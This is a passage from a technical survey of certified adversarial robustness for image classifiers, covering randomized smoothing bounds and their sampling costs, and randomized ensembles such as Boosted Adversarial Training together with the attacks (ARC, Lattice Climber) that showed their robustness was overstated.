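A standard formula from the privacy literature gives the amount of Gaussian noise needed for each η and γ. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the best choice of η and γ certifies a radius of 0.39σ. The formula requires η to be at most 1, so the certified radius never exceeds 0.57σ, even when all the noisy copies get the same label.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced this inequality with the Rényi divergence, which Pinot and colleagues also used for their bounds on a single noisy draw. Moving the image by a distance L changes the label distribution by a divergence of at most βL²/(2σ²). Li and colleagues calculated how much divergence it takes to change the winner of the vote. The least costly change makes the top two labels tie, which requires a divergence of at least

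−log( 1 − p_A − p_B + 2M ), where M = ( (p_A^(1−β) + p_B^(1−β)) / 2 )^(1/(1−β))

Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input, and the classifier's two most likely classes then have probabilities p_A and p_B. A perturbation of ℓ2 length L cannot change the most likely class if βL²/(2σ²) < −log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M) for some β > 1, where M is the power mean of p_A and p_B of order 1 − β. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the best β is about 1.45, which gives a certified radius of 1.03σ.

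### The half-space as the worst base classifier

Both arguments bound the change in the label distribution with a general-purpose inequality. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) asked directly which base classifier would lose the most votes to a given attack.

Suppose f returns label A for a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and the attacker moves the image by δ. The worst f labels a region as A that holds exactly this share of the copies of x and as few copies of x + δ as possible. To build the region, one compares the densities of the two clouds of copies at each point z:

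density around x + δ / density around x = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

The region consists of the points where this ratio is lowest, with just enough of them to hold a share p_A of the copies of x. The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The region is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a plane perpendicular to δ.

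The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, proves that no other region is worse than the half-space. Any other region that holds at least as many copies of x leaves out some points of low ratio and adds points of higher ratio. The added points hold at least as many copies of x as the omitted ones, so they also hold at least as many copies of x + δ.

The plane lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and the attack moves the image closer to it by ‖δ‖. Whatever f is, the probability of A after the attack is therefore at least

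Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The same argument, with a half-space on the far side, limits the probability of the runner-up to at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ )

Since Φ is an increasing function, A keeps its lead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is larger than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 1.28σ. This is 0.32 for σ = 0.25 and 0.64 for σ = 0.5. With σ = 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can lower the share of A from 90% to no less than 68%.

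The table compares this radius with those from the earlier arguments and with the one we get by applying the total variation bound for Gaussian pre-processing to the vote.

| Argument | p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 | p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 0.39σ | 0.55σ |
| Rényi divergence | 1.03σ | 1.91σ |
| Total variation | 1.05σ | 1.32σ |
| Neyman–Pearson | 1.28σ | 2.33σ |

By the total variation bound, the probability of A falls by at most 2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1. This reaches 0.4, enough to take A from 0.9 to 0.5 and end its majority, when the attack has length 1.05σ. But a fall that large requires the errors to begin at the plane halfway between x and x + δ, the split at which the two clouds differ most. Half-space errors that catch only 10% of the copies of x must begin 1.28σ from x, so an attack of length 1.05σ leaves A with at least 59% of the vote. As p_A approaches 1,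 the total variation radius stays below 1.35σ, while the Neyman–Pearson radius grows without limit.

With two classes, the radius equals σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Ford and colleagues used the same formula to approximate the distance from an image to an ordinary network's nearest error. For the smoothed classifier, the formula gives a lower bound on this distance that holds for every image.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve the bound using p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a half-space classifier with the same two probabilities whose vote the perturbation changes. If f is a two-class linear classifier, R is exactly the distance to its boundary. For other classifiers, R can be far smaller than the perturbation needed to change the vote. In the slab example, f classifies 93% of the noisy copies of the original image correctly and R is 0.37, although no perturbation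 of any length changes the vote.

### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. The certification procedure has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent label as the guess for A.
2. Run it on a much larger number n of fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count how often A appears.
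3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, a number that exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues use α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The guess and the estimate use separate samples because reusing one sample would inflate the estimate for a label that led by luck. The last step treats all other answers as votes for a single runner-up, so p_B becomes 1 − p_A. In practice this overestimates p_B only slightly, because most of the remaining votes usually go to one label.

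With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the confidence bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 1.26σ, close to the 1.28σ for an exact p_A of 0.9. Sampling error reduces the radius much more when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all n copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n), because a label with exactly this probability would receive all n votes with probability α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.8σ. The cap is 1.5σ for 100 samples and 4.35σ for a million.

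A defender who needs only a prediction, not a certificate, can use fewer samples. The prediction procedure compares the counts of the top two labels and abstains unless a fair coin would be very unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, 100 samples gave 65% correct answers and 12% abstentions in 0.15 seconds per image, while 10,000 samples gave 69% correct answers and 1% abstentions in 15 seconds per image. An attacker can exploit the abstentions, because a perturbation slightly shorter than R may reduce the top label's share to just over one half. At that point g still returns the right label, but the sampling procedure usually abstains.

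### A deterministic classifier behind random samples

The certificate applies to g, which is deterministic. The random samples only estimate its answer, much as random noise in Bishop's analysis only approximates a penalty that one could calculate directly. For a linear base classifier, p_A has an exact formula, so no sampling is needed. The robustness of g therefore comes from averaging f over a region much larger than the attacker's budget, not from randomness in the answers.

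The sampled estimate is reliable only if the attacker can't predict the noise. An attacker who knew the 100 noise vectors in advance could search for an image that the model misclassifies under most of them, even if it rarely misclassifies that image under random noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explicitly excludes this case. The attacker in that paper knows the architecture and all the parameters, but the defender draws the noise only after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. Averaging over the noise doesn't help an attacker within the certified radius, because the guarantee already covers the worst perturbation for the average.

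### Base classifiers that can read noisy images

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it gives no useful certificate if the classifier fails under noise. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 resolution has 150,528 pixel values, so a noise vector with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194. This is about 100 times the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at that noise level. A network trained only on clean photographs has had no training examples like these noisy images.

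Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on noisy images. They justify this with Jensen's inequality, as Liu and colleagues did for Random Self-Ensemble. Certified accuracy was highest when the training noise had the same σ as the prediction noise, and too little training noise reduced it more than too much. Li and colleagues add a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on the clean and noisy versions of an image. They state that such training only improves the certificate provided by the noise at prediction and is not a defense by itself.

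An alternative is denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020. One network removes the noise and a second classifies the result, so the second can be an ordinary classifier trained on clean images. The two networks together form the base classifier f, so the proof holds regardless of the denoiser's quality. A poor denoiser lowers p_A, which shrinks the certificate.

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues used diffusion models as denoisers. These models generate images by removing noise step by step, and a single step is enough here. According to Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, diffusion denoisers have given the best certified accuracy at small radii. (Diffusion models also serve as defenses without a certificate, where attacks have to measure the benefit.)

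Smoothing therefore explains robustness only if the base classifier is trained on noisy images. This training makes the classifier accurate on heavily noised copies of each image, and the vote over those copies turns that accuracy into a guarantee against small perturbations.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 for a 110-layer network, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

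| Noise σ | No attack | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros follow from the sampling cap of 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, for example, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95.

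These guarantees are much stronger than the total variation guarantees for a single noisy draw. On the same pixel scale, Pinot and colleagues' network with σ = 0.25 had a guaranteed accuracy of 44% at a budget of 0.25 and 14% at 0.5. The smoothed classifier reaches 61% and 42%, although its accuracy without an attack is lower (77% compared with 82%). Its guarantees are stronger because a vote stays correct as long as wrong answers are in the minority, and because the certificate uses each image's own p_A, whereas the total variation bound uses only the average accuracy.

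The strongest rival certificates at the time came from Wong and colleagues, who trained networks whose layers an algorithm could check. When smoothing used the same small architecture for its base classifier, it certified more images than their method at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that training a network to be checkable restricts it, and can push many of its filters to zero. Smoothing doesn't limit how complicated the base classifier can be.

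Lecuyer and colleagues trained the first ImageNet classifier with a certificate. In 2019, the tight bound gave certified accuracies of 49% at a radius of 0.5 (σ = 0.25), 37% at 1.0 (σ = 0.5), 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0 (both σ = 1.0). Without an attack, the classifiers with σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 were 67%, 57% and 44% accurate. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value by all 255 brightness steps, or a thousand values by 8 steps each.

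In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 56.1% for standard smoothing on ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of only 0.14. Certifying an image at this radius requires only about 61% of the vote. The 2019 classifier with the same σ had 57% accuracy without an attack and 46% at a radius of 0.5, so the 2026 result does not show progress in accuracy. It comes from a study of how much computation smoothing requires, which used a residual network, as in 2019, and allowed a higher failure probability of 5%.

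### A different noise level for each image

More noise raises the largest radius that sampling can certify but lowers accuracy at small radii. The best σ differs between images because some are classified consistently under more noise than others. Suppose the votes for one image are unanimous at σ = 0.25 but only 70% agree at σ = 1, while 99% agree for another image at σ = 1. The first image has a certified radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 0.52 at σ = 1. The second could have a radius of 2.3 at σ = 1 but at most 0.95 at σ = 0.25, the largest radius that sampling can certify with that much noise.

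If σ were chosen separately for each image, an attacker could change the noise level by changing the image. The derivation of R would not cover this case, because it compares two Gaussian distributions with the same spread. In high dimensions, even slightly different spreads are easy to tell apart. For CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 13.9 and noise with σ = 0.26 a length of about 14.4, and the length varies by only about 0.18 from draw to draw. A worst-case base classifier could therefore label the two differently. This is why proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma leave little freedom to vary σ, as Súkeník and colleagues showed in 2022.

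Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring σ to stay constant within the certified region. Their proof uses another form of the bound, in which Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. This bound holds as usual inside a ball where σ is constant, no matter how σ varies outside the ball.

Sun and colleagues smooth two models. The first, the variance estimator, chooses σ from a short list, and the second classifies the image with that σ. Choosing σ is a classification problem too, so smoothing can certify a radius within which the choice doesn't change. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii, and their failure probabilities add up. The estimator uses noise at least as large as the largest σ on the list, so that the sampling cap on its radius doesn't limit the final one. To train the estimator, they label each training image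 with the σ that gives the largest certified radius, estimated from 100 samples.

On CIFAR-10, the reported relative improvements in certified accuracy over earlier input-dependent methods are 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. (A relative improvement of 15.6% would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to about 46%.) On ImageNet, the reported gains are 8.6% at a radius of 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5. Prediction takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. Some of the earlier methods stored a region with its own σ for each test image, so a prediction could depend on which images had come before. The variance estimator removes the need to store these regions.

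### ℓ∞ budgets in high dimension

Given only p_A and p_B, the perturbations that Gaussian smoothing provably resists form exactly an ℓ2 ball. Many benchmarks instead limit the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, a perturbation of a d-dimensional input can have an ℓ2 norm as large as ε√d, so the certified ℓ2 radius must be at least that large to cover every allowed perturbation.

For CIFAR-10, a budget of 8 brightness steps corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best certified accuracy in the 2019 table is only 14% even at the smaller radius of 1.5. For ImageNet, one brightness step corresponds to 1.52, two steps to 3.04 and eight steps to 12.2. The 2019 classifiers therefore certify about 29% of images for one step and about 12% for two. Three steps require a radius of 4.6, which exceeds the sampling cap even for σ = 1.

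Changing the noise distribution doesn't help much if the noise is still independent across pixels. Suppose the attacker brightens every pixel value by ε. Total brightness rises by dε, while the noise changes it by only about σ√d, whatever its distribution. The sum of so many independent numbers is nearly Gaussian, so if the base classifier looks only at total brightness, the attack changes the vote once ε√d exceeds about σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A certificate that uses only the base classifier's label probabilities must hold for this classifier too, so the noise on each pixel has to grow in proportion to ε√d.

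Higher resolution would not reduce the certified ℓ∞ budget if the classifier's tolerance for noise grew in proportion to image width. Cohen and colleagues consider an image with twice the height and width and a base classifier that first averages each square of four pixels. Averaging halves the noise, so the classifier tolerates twice the σ and has twice the certified ℓ2 radius. The largest ℓ2 length of a perturbation within a given ℓ∞ budget also doubles, so the certified ℓ∞ budget stays the same. In practice, ImageNet images are seven times as wide as CIFAR-10 images, but the ImageNet classifiers do not tolerate seven times as much noise. The ImageNet classifiers also have to distinguish a thousand categories instead of ten.

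### The cost of sampling

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds on one graphics processor in 2019, so a test on 500 images took about 15 hours. Certifying a small radius takes fewer samples, but Zargarbashi and colleagues still describe 2,000 runs of the network per image as typical, which they consider too much computation for many uses.

One proposal is to replace the certificate with a test that needs less computation, such as whether the network's confidence on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The threshold is chosen on a set of unlabeled images so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the test even though an attack has changed their label. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, 56.1% of images passed the test, while 70.1% passed the full certificate. The test needed 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. When images that failed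 the test were then given the full certificate, 72.4% passed one or the other, at an average of 829 runs per image.

The faster test needs less computation because its guarantee is weaker. It limits only the average probability of failure over all images, whereas the full certificate limits the probability for each image. False approvals could therefore be much more common in one category than in the rest, and an attacker who can choose which images to submit could concentrate on that category.

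## Boosted Adversarial Training and the missing pure equilibrium

Randomized smoothing produces a deterministic classifier, whereas in the mixed-strategy account the defender gains by continuing to choose at random. Pinot and colleagues argued for this account in 2020 by modeling the contest between attacker and defender as a game and proving that it has no equilibrium in pure strategies. They also proved that the defender can improve on any single classifier by choosing at random between it and a second one, and they turned this proof into a defense called Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT).

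### An attacker who pays for moving inputs

In this game, inputs belong to one of two classes, +1 and −1. The defender picks a classifier h that labels each input by the sign of a continuous function. The attacker picks a map φ that moves each input by at most the budget ε, and φ may treat the two classes differently. The attacker then receives

(error rate of h on the moved inputs) − λ Ω(φ)

and the defender loses the same amount. Ω is the cost of the attack, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Under the mass penalty, Ω is the share of inputs that the attacker moves. Under the norm penalty, it is the average distance of the moves. Pinot and colleagues justify these costs by the attacker's limited computing power and the risk of detection. With λ = 0, the attacker's best payoff is the ordinary adversarial risk.

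The theorem requires the penalty. Pinot and colleagues show that the game has a trivial equilibrium without it. In their example, each input is a single number, and the two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. Their inputs follow Gaussian distributions centered at 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier puts its boundary at zero and errs on 15.9% of inputs. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move every input of class +1 left by 0.5 and every input of class −1 right by 0.5. This shifts the centers to 0.5 and −0.5 and raises the error rate to 30.9%. The best boundary is still at zero, so neither player gains by changing strategy.

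However, only 15% of inputs lie on the correct side within 0.5 of the boundary, and moving the other 85% doesn't make any right answer wrong. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for moving every input and 0.015 for moving only the 15%. Even a tiny penalty makes the attacker stop moving the rest, and then a boundary at zero is no longer the defender's best reply.

According to Pinot and colleagues, Brückner and Scheffer had already modeled the contest between attacker and defender in 2011 as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other replies to it, and Rota Bulò and colleagues studied a zero-sum version in 2017. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) gave the defender a fixed list of classifiers to draw from. They compute an equilibrium with multiplicative weights, which repeatedly finds the best perturbation against the current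 mixture and then shifts probability away from the classifiers it fools. The attacker generally has to randomize too. These earlier zero-sum models restrict the players' choices, for example to finite lists, so that classical theorems guarantee an equilibrium. Those theorems do not cover a defender who may pick any classifier.

### Why no pair of choices is stable

Under the mass penalty, moving an input raises the attacker's payoff by 1 − λ if the move turns a right answer into a wrong one, and lowers it by λ otherwise. The attacker's best response to h is therefore to move exactly the correctly classified inputs within ε of the boundary. Under the norm penalty, the attacker moves the same inputs, but only as far as the boundary.

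The defender's best reply to a given attack is to label each region with the class that is more common there after the attack. The attacker has moved every input of class +1 out of the strip of width ε on the +1 side of the boundary. The inputs of class −1 in the strip stay there, because h already gets them wrong. Pinot and colleagues assume that both classes occur everywhere, so there are always some of these inputs. The strip now contains only class −1, and the defender should relabel it. Hence h is never the best reply to the best attack on h, and no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

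This argument assumes that h has a boundary. If nine out of ten inputs in every region belong to class +1, the best classifier always answers +1. The attacker cannot change that answer, so it has no reason to move any inputs, and neither player gains by changing strategy. This is an exception to the theorem as stated, but it doesn't matter for useful classifiers.

### Transferable attacks and adversarial training

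Pinot and colleagues conclude from the theorem that transferable attacks, which work against a wide range of classifiers, are never as good as tailored ones. They compare two orders of play. If the attacker has to choose φ first and the defender replies, the attacker can secure at most

sup over φ of inf over h of the payoff

and if the defender has to choose first, the attacker can secure

inf over h of sup over φ of the payoff

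The first value is never larger than the second. Pinot and colleagues infer from the missing equilibrium that it is strictly smaller.

That inference requires both players to have a best choice, which Pinot and colleagues do not prove for their game. If a player has no best choice, the two values can be equal even though the game has no equilibrium. For example, an attacker who names any number below 1 and receives that amount can always do better by naming a number closer to 1. Even if the two values differ, the difference can be small. In the Gaussian example, they are equal without the mass penalty, and the penalty changes the payoff by at most λ, so with it they differ by at most λ.

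The defender in this comparison also knows the attack and picks the best classifier against it. Researchers usually call an attack transferable if examples made against one network also fool another that never trained on them, and the theorem does not establish how often that happens.

They also conclude that adversarial training can never give a perfect defense, because a different attack φ′ becomes optimal once a classifier has learned to resist φ. The optimal attack does change, but φ′ may do much less damage than φ did. For example, *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* proves that if the two classes lie more than 2ε apart, some deterministic classifier has zero adversarial risk. The theorem excludes this case only by assuming that both classes occur everywhere. Adversarial training also recomputes the attack at every update to lower the worst-case loss, which can have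 a minimum even without an equilibrium.

### Mixing a classifier with the reply to its attack

A game can lack a pure equilibrium even when the defender gains nothing by randomizing. For example, in a version of matching pennies, the defender loses one point if the coins match, nothing if they differ, and half a point for sitting out the round. No pure equilibrium exists, because a defender who knows which side the attacker will show does better by showing the other side than by sitting out. But sitting out limits the loss to half a point, and no random strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss because the attacker can toss a fair coin, so only the attacker needs to randomize.

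Pinot and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem. Let h₁ be any classifier, φ the best attack on it, and h₂ the best reply to φ, which relabels the zone that the attacker emptied. The defender draws h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α. Under the mass penalty, the mixture has a lower penalized risk than h₁ whenever

max(λ, 1 − λ) < α < 1

The proof needs h₂ to relabel only the strip on the +1 side. Four groups of inputs then matter, and the table gives the attacker's best net payoff for an input in each group.

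| Inputs | Against h₁ | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Class +1 in the strip | 1 − λ | 1 − λ |
| Class −1 in the strip | 1 | α |
| Class +1 beyond the strip, within ε of it | 0 | 0 |
| Class −1 across the boundary, within ε of the strip | 1 − λ | α − λ |

The condition on α comes from the third row. Moving such an input into the strip now fools h₂, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 − α but incurs a penalty of λ. If α is above 1 − λ, the penalty exceeds the gain. The same condition applies to the second row, where h₂ classifies the inputs correctly. The attacker could still make both classifiers fail by moving these inputs out of the strip, but the penalty would again exceed the gain.

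The second and fourth rows each improve by 1 − α, so the total improvement is 1 − α times the share of inputs in these two groups. Since 1 − α must be smaller than λ, the guaranteed improvement approaches zero as the penalty does. With λ = 0.01, h₂ must answer fewer than 1% of queries. For the norm penalty, the condition is α > max(1 − λδ, λ(ε − δ)), where δ is the distance that the relabeled zone keeps from inputs beyond the attacker's reach, so h₂ must answer less than a fraction λδ of queries.

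In the Gaussian example, whether mixing helps depends on the penalty. The full best reply relabels both strips, from −0.5 to 0 and from 0 to 0.5. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.95, mixing lowers the attacker's penalized payoff from 29.4% to 28.1%. Without a penalty, mixing raises the adversarial risk from 30.9% to 31.1%. The mixture makes inputs between 0.5 and 1 from the boundary vulnerable whenever the defender draws h₂. A penalized attacker ignores these inputs because attacking them would succeed only 5% of the time and incur a penalty of 0.1. An unpenalized attacker moves them anyway, which raises the risk because there are more of them than inputs within 0.5 of the boundary.

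The theorem considers only deterministic attacks, but once the defender has fixed the mixture, the attacker gains nothing by randomizing. A random attack's expected score is an average of the scores of its possible moves, which can't exceed the best of them. Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both players randomize. For the game without a penalty, *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* later proved that approximate mixed equilibria always exist.

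### Eight attacks, seven, and six and a half

Pinot and colleagues use stars and crosses on a plane to illustrate the benefit of mixing. A straight boundary separates the two classes, and the attacker can move 8 points across it. Adversarial training bends the boundary, which prevents 5 of these attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, so 7 attacks succeed.

The mixture draws either the straight boundary or, with equal probability, a second classifier that labels a zone on the star side as "cross". Six of the old attacks move crosses into this zone and now succeed only half the time. Three stars outside the zone become vulnerable, also half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is

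8 − 6 × ½ + 3 × ½ = 6.5

which is lower than the 7 for adversarial training.

The example doesn't give an error count for the second classifier on its own. By the same count, it resists the six attacks on crosses but fails on the two remaining stars and the three newly vulnerable ones. That makes 5 errors, so this deterministic classifier does better than the mixture, which has 6.5. The second classifier answers "star" in a smaller region than the first and is otherwise identical. Any move that fools the second classifier on a cross therefore also fools the first, and the reverse holds on stars. So the matching penny gap is zero at every point, and the mixture's 6.5 is the average of the two classifiers' errors, 8 and 5.

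### How Boosted Adversarial Training builds the mixture

Boosting is a family of methods that train each new model on the mistakes of the earlier ones. BAT applies this idea to attacks:

1. Train a network h₁ with adversarial training.
2. Make adversarial examples against h₁ from the training images.
3. Train a second network h₂ on those examples in the ordinary way, without further attacks.
4. For each query, draw h₁ with probability 0.8 and h₂ with probability 0.2.

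Pinot and colleagues chose the probabilities by trying several values. Both networks have 28 layers. The attacker uses the exact weighted average over h₁ and h₂, so its gradients have no sampling error. It takes 100 steps instead of the 20 used in training. The table shows accuracy with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Data and defense | No attack | PGD, ℓ∞ budget 0.031 | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 budget 0.4 | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 budget 0.8 |
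|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83% | 42% | 60% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, BAT | 80% | 55% | 60% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 58% | 26% | 38% | 22% |
| CIFAR-100, BAT | 56% | 40% | 45% | 38% |

BAT's 13-point lead under PGD on CIFAR-10 is over a network other than its own h₁. In the supplementary results, the mixture with 55% accuracy started from an h₁ with 46%, a gain of 9 points. When BAT started from the comparison network, which had 42% accuracy, it reached 52%.

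The 55% is also too high to be the true accuracy under the worst attack. Training h₂ in the ordinary way leaves it with no robustness of its own, as Dbouk and Shanbhag point out in their 2023 analysis, so an attacker can fool it on practically any image. On the 46% of images where h₁ resists, the attacker can target h₂ and reduce the accuracy to 0.8. On the other 54%, the attacker can target h₁ and leave at most 0.2. The accuracy is therefore at most

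0.46 × 0.8 + 0.54 × 0.2 = 47.6%

Pinot and colleagues repeated their attack from three random starting points, found that doubling the number of steps made no difference, and confirmed that accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. These checks don't test whether averaging the two networks gives a good direction of attack.

### Attacking one classifier at a time

A year before BAT, Perdomo and Singer warned in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that BAT's results depended on this weakness in the attack.

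Their explanation begins with linear classifiers. The gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of the individual gradients, so the attacker is effectively attacking another linear classifier, which may not be in the mixture. Suppose the defender draws f₁ or f₂ with equal probability, the boundaries of both lie 0.6 from the image, and the directions toward them are 120 degrees apart. An attacker with a budget of 1 can cross either boundary, but not both. The averaged gradient at the image points midway between the two directions. A step of length 1 along it gets only 0.5 closer to each boundary and fools neither classifier. Measured accuracy therefore stays at 100%, although the true worst case is 50%.

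The loss function adds to the problem. Averaging the 0/1 loss would be correct, since this average is the mixture's error probability, but gradient attacks need a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy. Suppose there are two classes, and one perturbation lowers the probability of the right label to 0.55 in both classifiers, while another lowers it to 0.4 in f₁ and leaves it at 0.99 in f₂. The first perturbation fools neither classifier and has an average cross-entropy of 0.60. The second fools f₁ but has an average of only 0.46, so the attacker chooses the first. Consistent with this, an attack on BAT with an ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 became weaker when the attacker kept the highest-loss result of ten random starts instead of using one, and measured accuracy rose from 69.3% to 70.1%.

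Dbouk and Shanbhag instead propose ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), which takes the classifiers in turn, starting with the one the defender draws most often. For each one, it estimates the classifier's nearest boundary and adds a push toward it, large enough to cross the boundary despite the earlier pushes. It then rescales the perturbation to fit the budget and keeps the change unless the mixture's expected accuracy has risen. For neural networks, it repeats this in many small steps. For two-class linear classifiers that all label the image correctly, ARC, unlike the averaged attack, is guaranteed to fool at least one of them whenever this is possible.

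Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BAT mixtures anew and attacked them both ways.

| Data, network and budget | Adversarial training alone | BAT, averaged attack | BAT, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, ℓ2 128/255 | 62.4% | 69.2% | 55.4% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
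| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In every setting Dbouk and Shanbhag tested, including three further architectures on CIFAR-10, the mixture was less accurate under ARC than its adversarially trained member alone. The single networks in the table were attacked with PGD rather than ARC, which could have favored them. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of drawing h₁, using ARC throughout, and accuracy was highest when the defender always drew h₁. Zhang and colleagues also broke BAT independently in 2022.

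Low transfer between networks doesn't prevent attacks on a mixture either. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method for giving networks different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on adversarial examples made against the others. Drawing one of the three at random gave 43.4% accuracy under the averaged attack and 14.9% under ARC, which means that ARC's perturbations fooled about 2.6 of the 3 networks on average.

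### Where the weak spots overlap

Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2023), in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, describe the attacker's problem geometrically. A classifier's vulnerability region at an image is the set of inputs within the budget that the classifier misclassifies. To fool several classifiers at once, the attacker needs an input that lies in all of their regions. Suppose the defender draws f₁ with probability q₁ and f₂ with probability q₂, and both label the original image correctly.

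| Vulnerability regions at the image | Highest error probability an attack can reach |
|---|---|
| Neither classifier has one | 0 |
| Only f₂ has one | q₂ |
| Both have one, without overlap | the larger of q₁ and q₂ |
| The two regions overlap | 1 |

An attack on the average loss works well when the regions overlap broadly, but can miss both regions when they don't overlap. ARC handles regions without overlap, but may fool only one classifier when the overlap is small. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) compared the two attacks by rotating two linear classifiers relative to each other, from identical to opposite directions. Each attack was stronger at some angles, so accuracy under ARC alone can still overstate a mixture's robustness.

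Their own attack is meant to combine the advantages. It first fools one classifier, then looks for an input that also fools a second, and continues through the list, skipping any classifier it can't add. For two-class linear classifiers, the result is provably maximal, meaning that no perturbation fools the same classifiers and one more. A maximal attack isn't necessarily the best one. In one of their examples with four classifiers, the attack fools f₃, fails to add f₂, adds f₄ and fails to add f₁, for an error probability of q₃ + q₄. Another perturbation fools f₁ and f₄ together, which is better for the attacker if the defender draws f₁ more often than f₃.

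Finding the best perturbation against a mixture is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, because the attacker must satisfy as many as possible of a set of linear inequalities. This difficulty protects the mixture only by obstructing the attacker's search, and with two or three classifiers the attacker can try every combination.

### What a mixture can gain at best

In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out when a mixture has a lower adversarial risk than its members. Let η₁ and η₂ be the adversarial risks of two classifiers, and let p be the share of images where an attacker can fool either one but never both with the same perturbation. Mixing helps if and only if

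p > |η₁ − η₂|

In that case, the best mixture always draws each classifier with probability one half, and its adversarial risk is ½(η₁ + η₂ − p). Otherwise the defender should use the more robust classifier alone.

BAT does badly by this criterion because its second member isn't robust. With η₁ = 0.54 and η₂ = 1, p would have to exceed 0.46, so for at least 85% of the images where h₁ can fail, there would have to be no perturbation that fools both h₁ and h₂. Even if this were true of all of them, the best mixture would weight the two equally and have an accuracy of 50%. The theorem also rules out an uneven split, such as 80 to 20 or 90 to 10, as the only optimum, although such a split had seemed best in experiments with the averaged attack.

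For M classifiers with adversarial risks η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, the mixture's adversarial risk lies between two limits:

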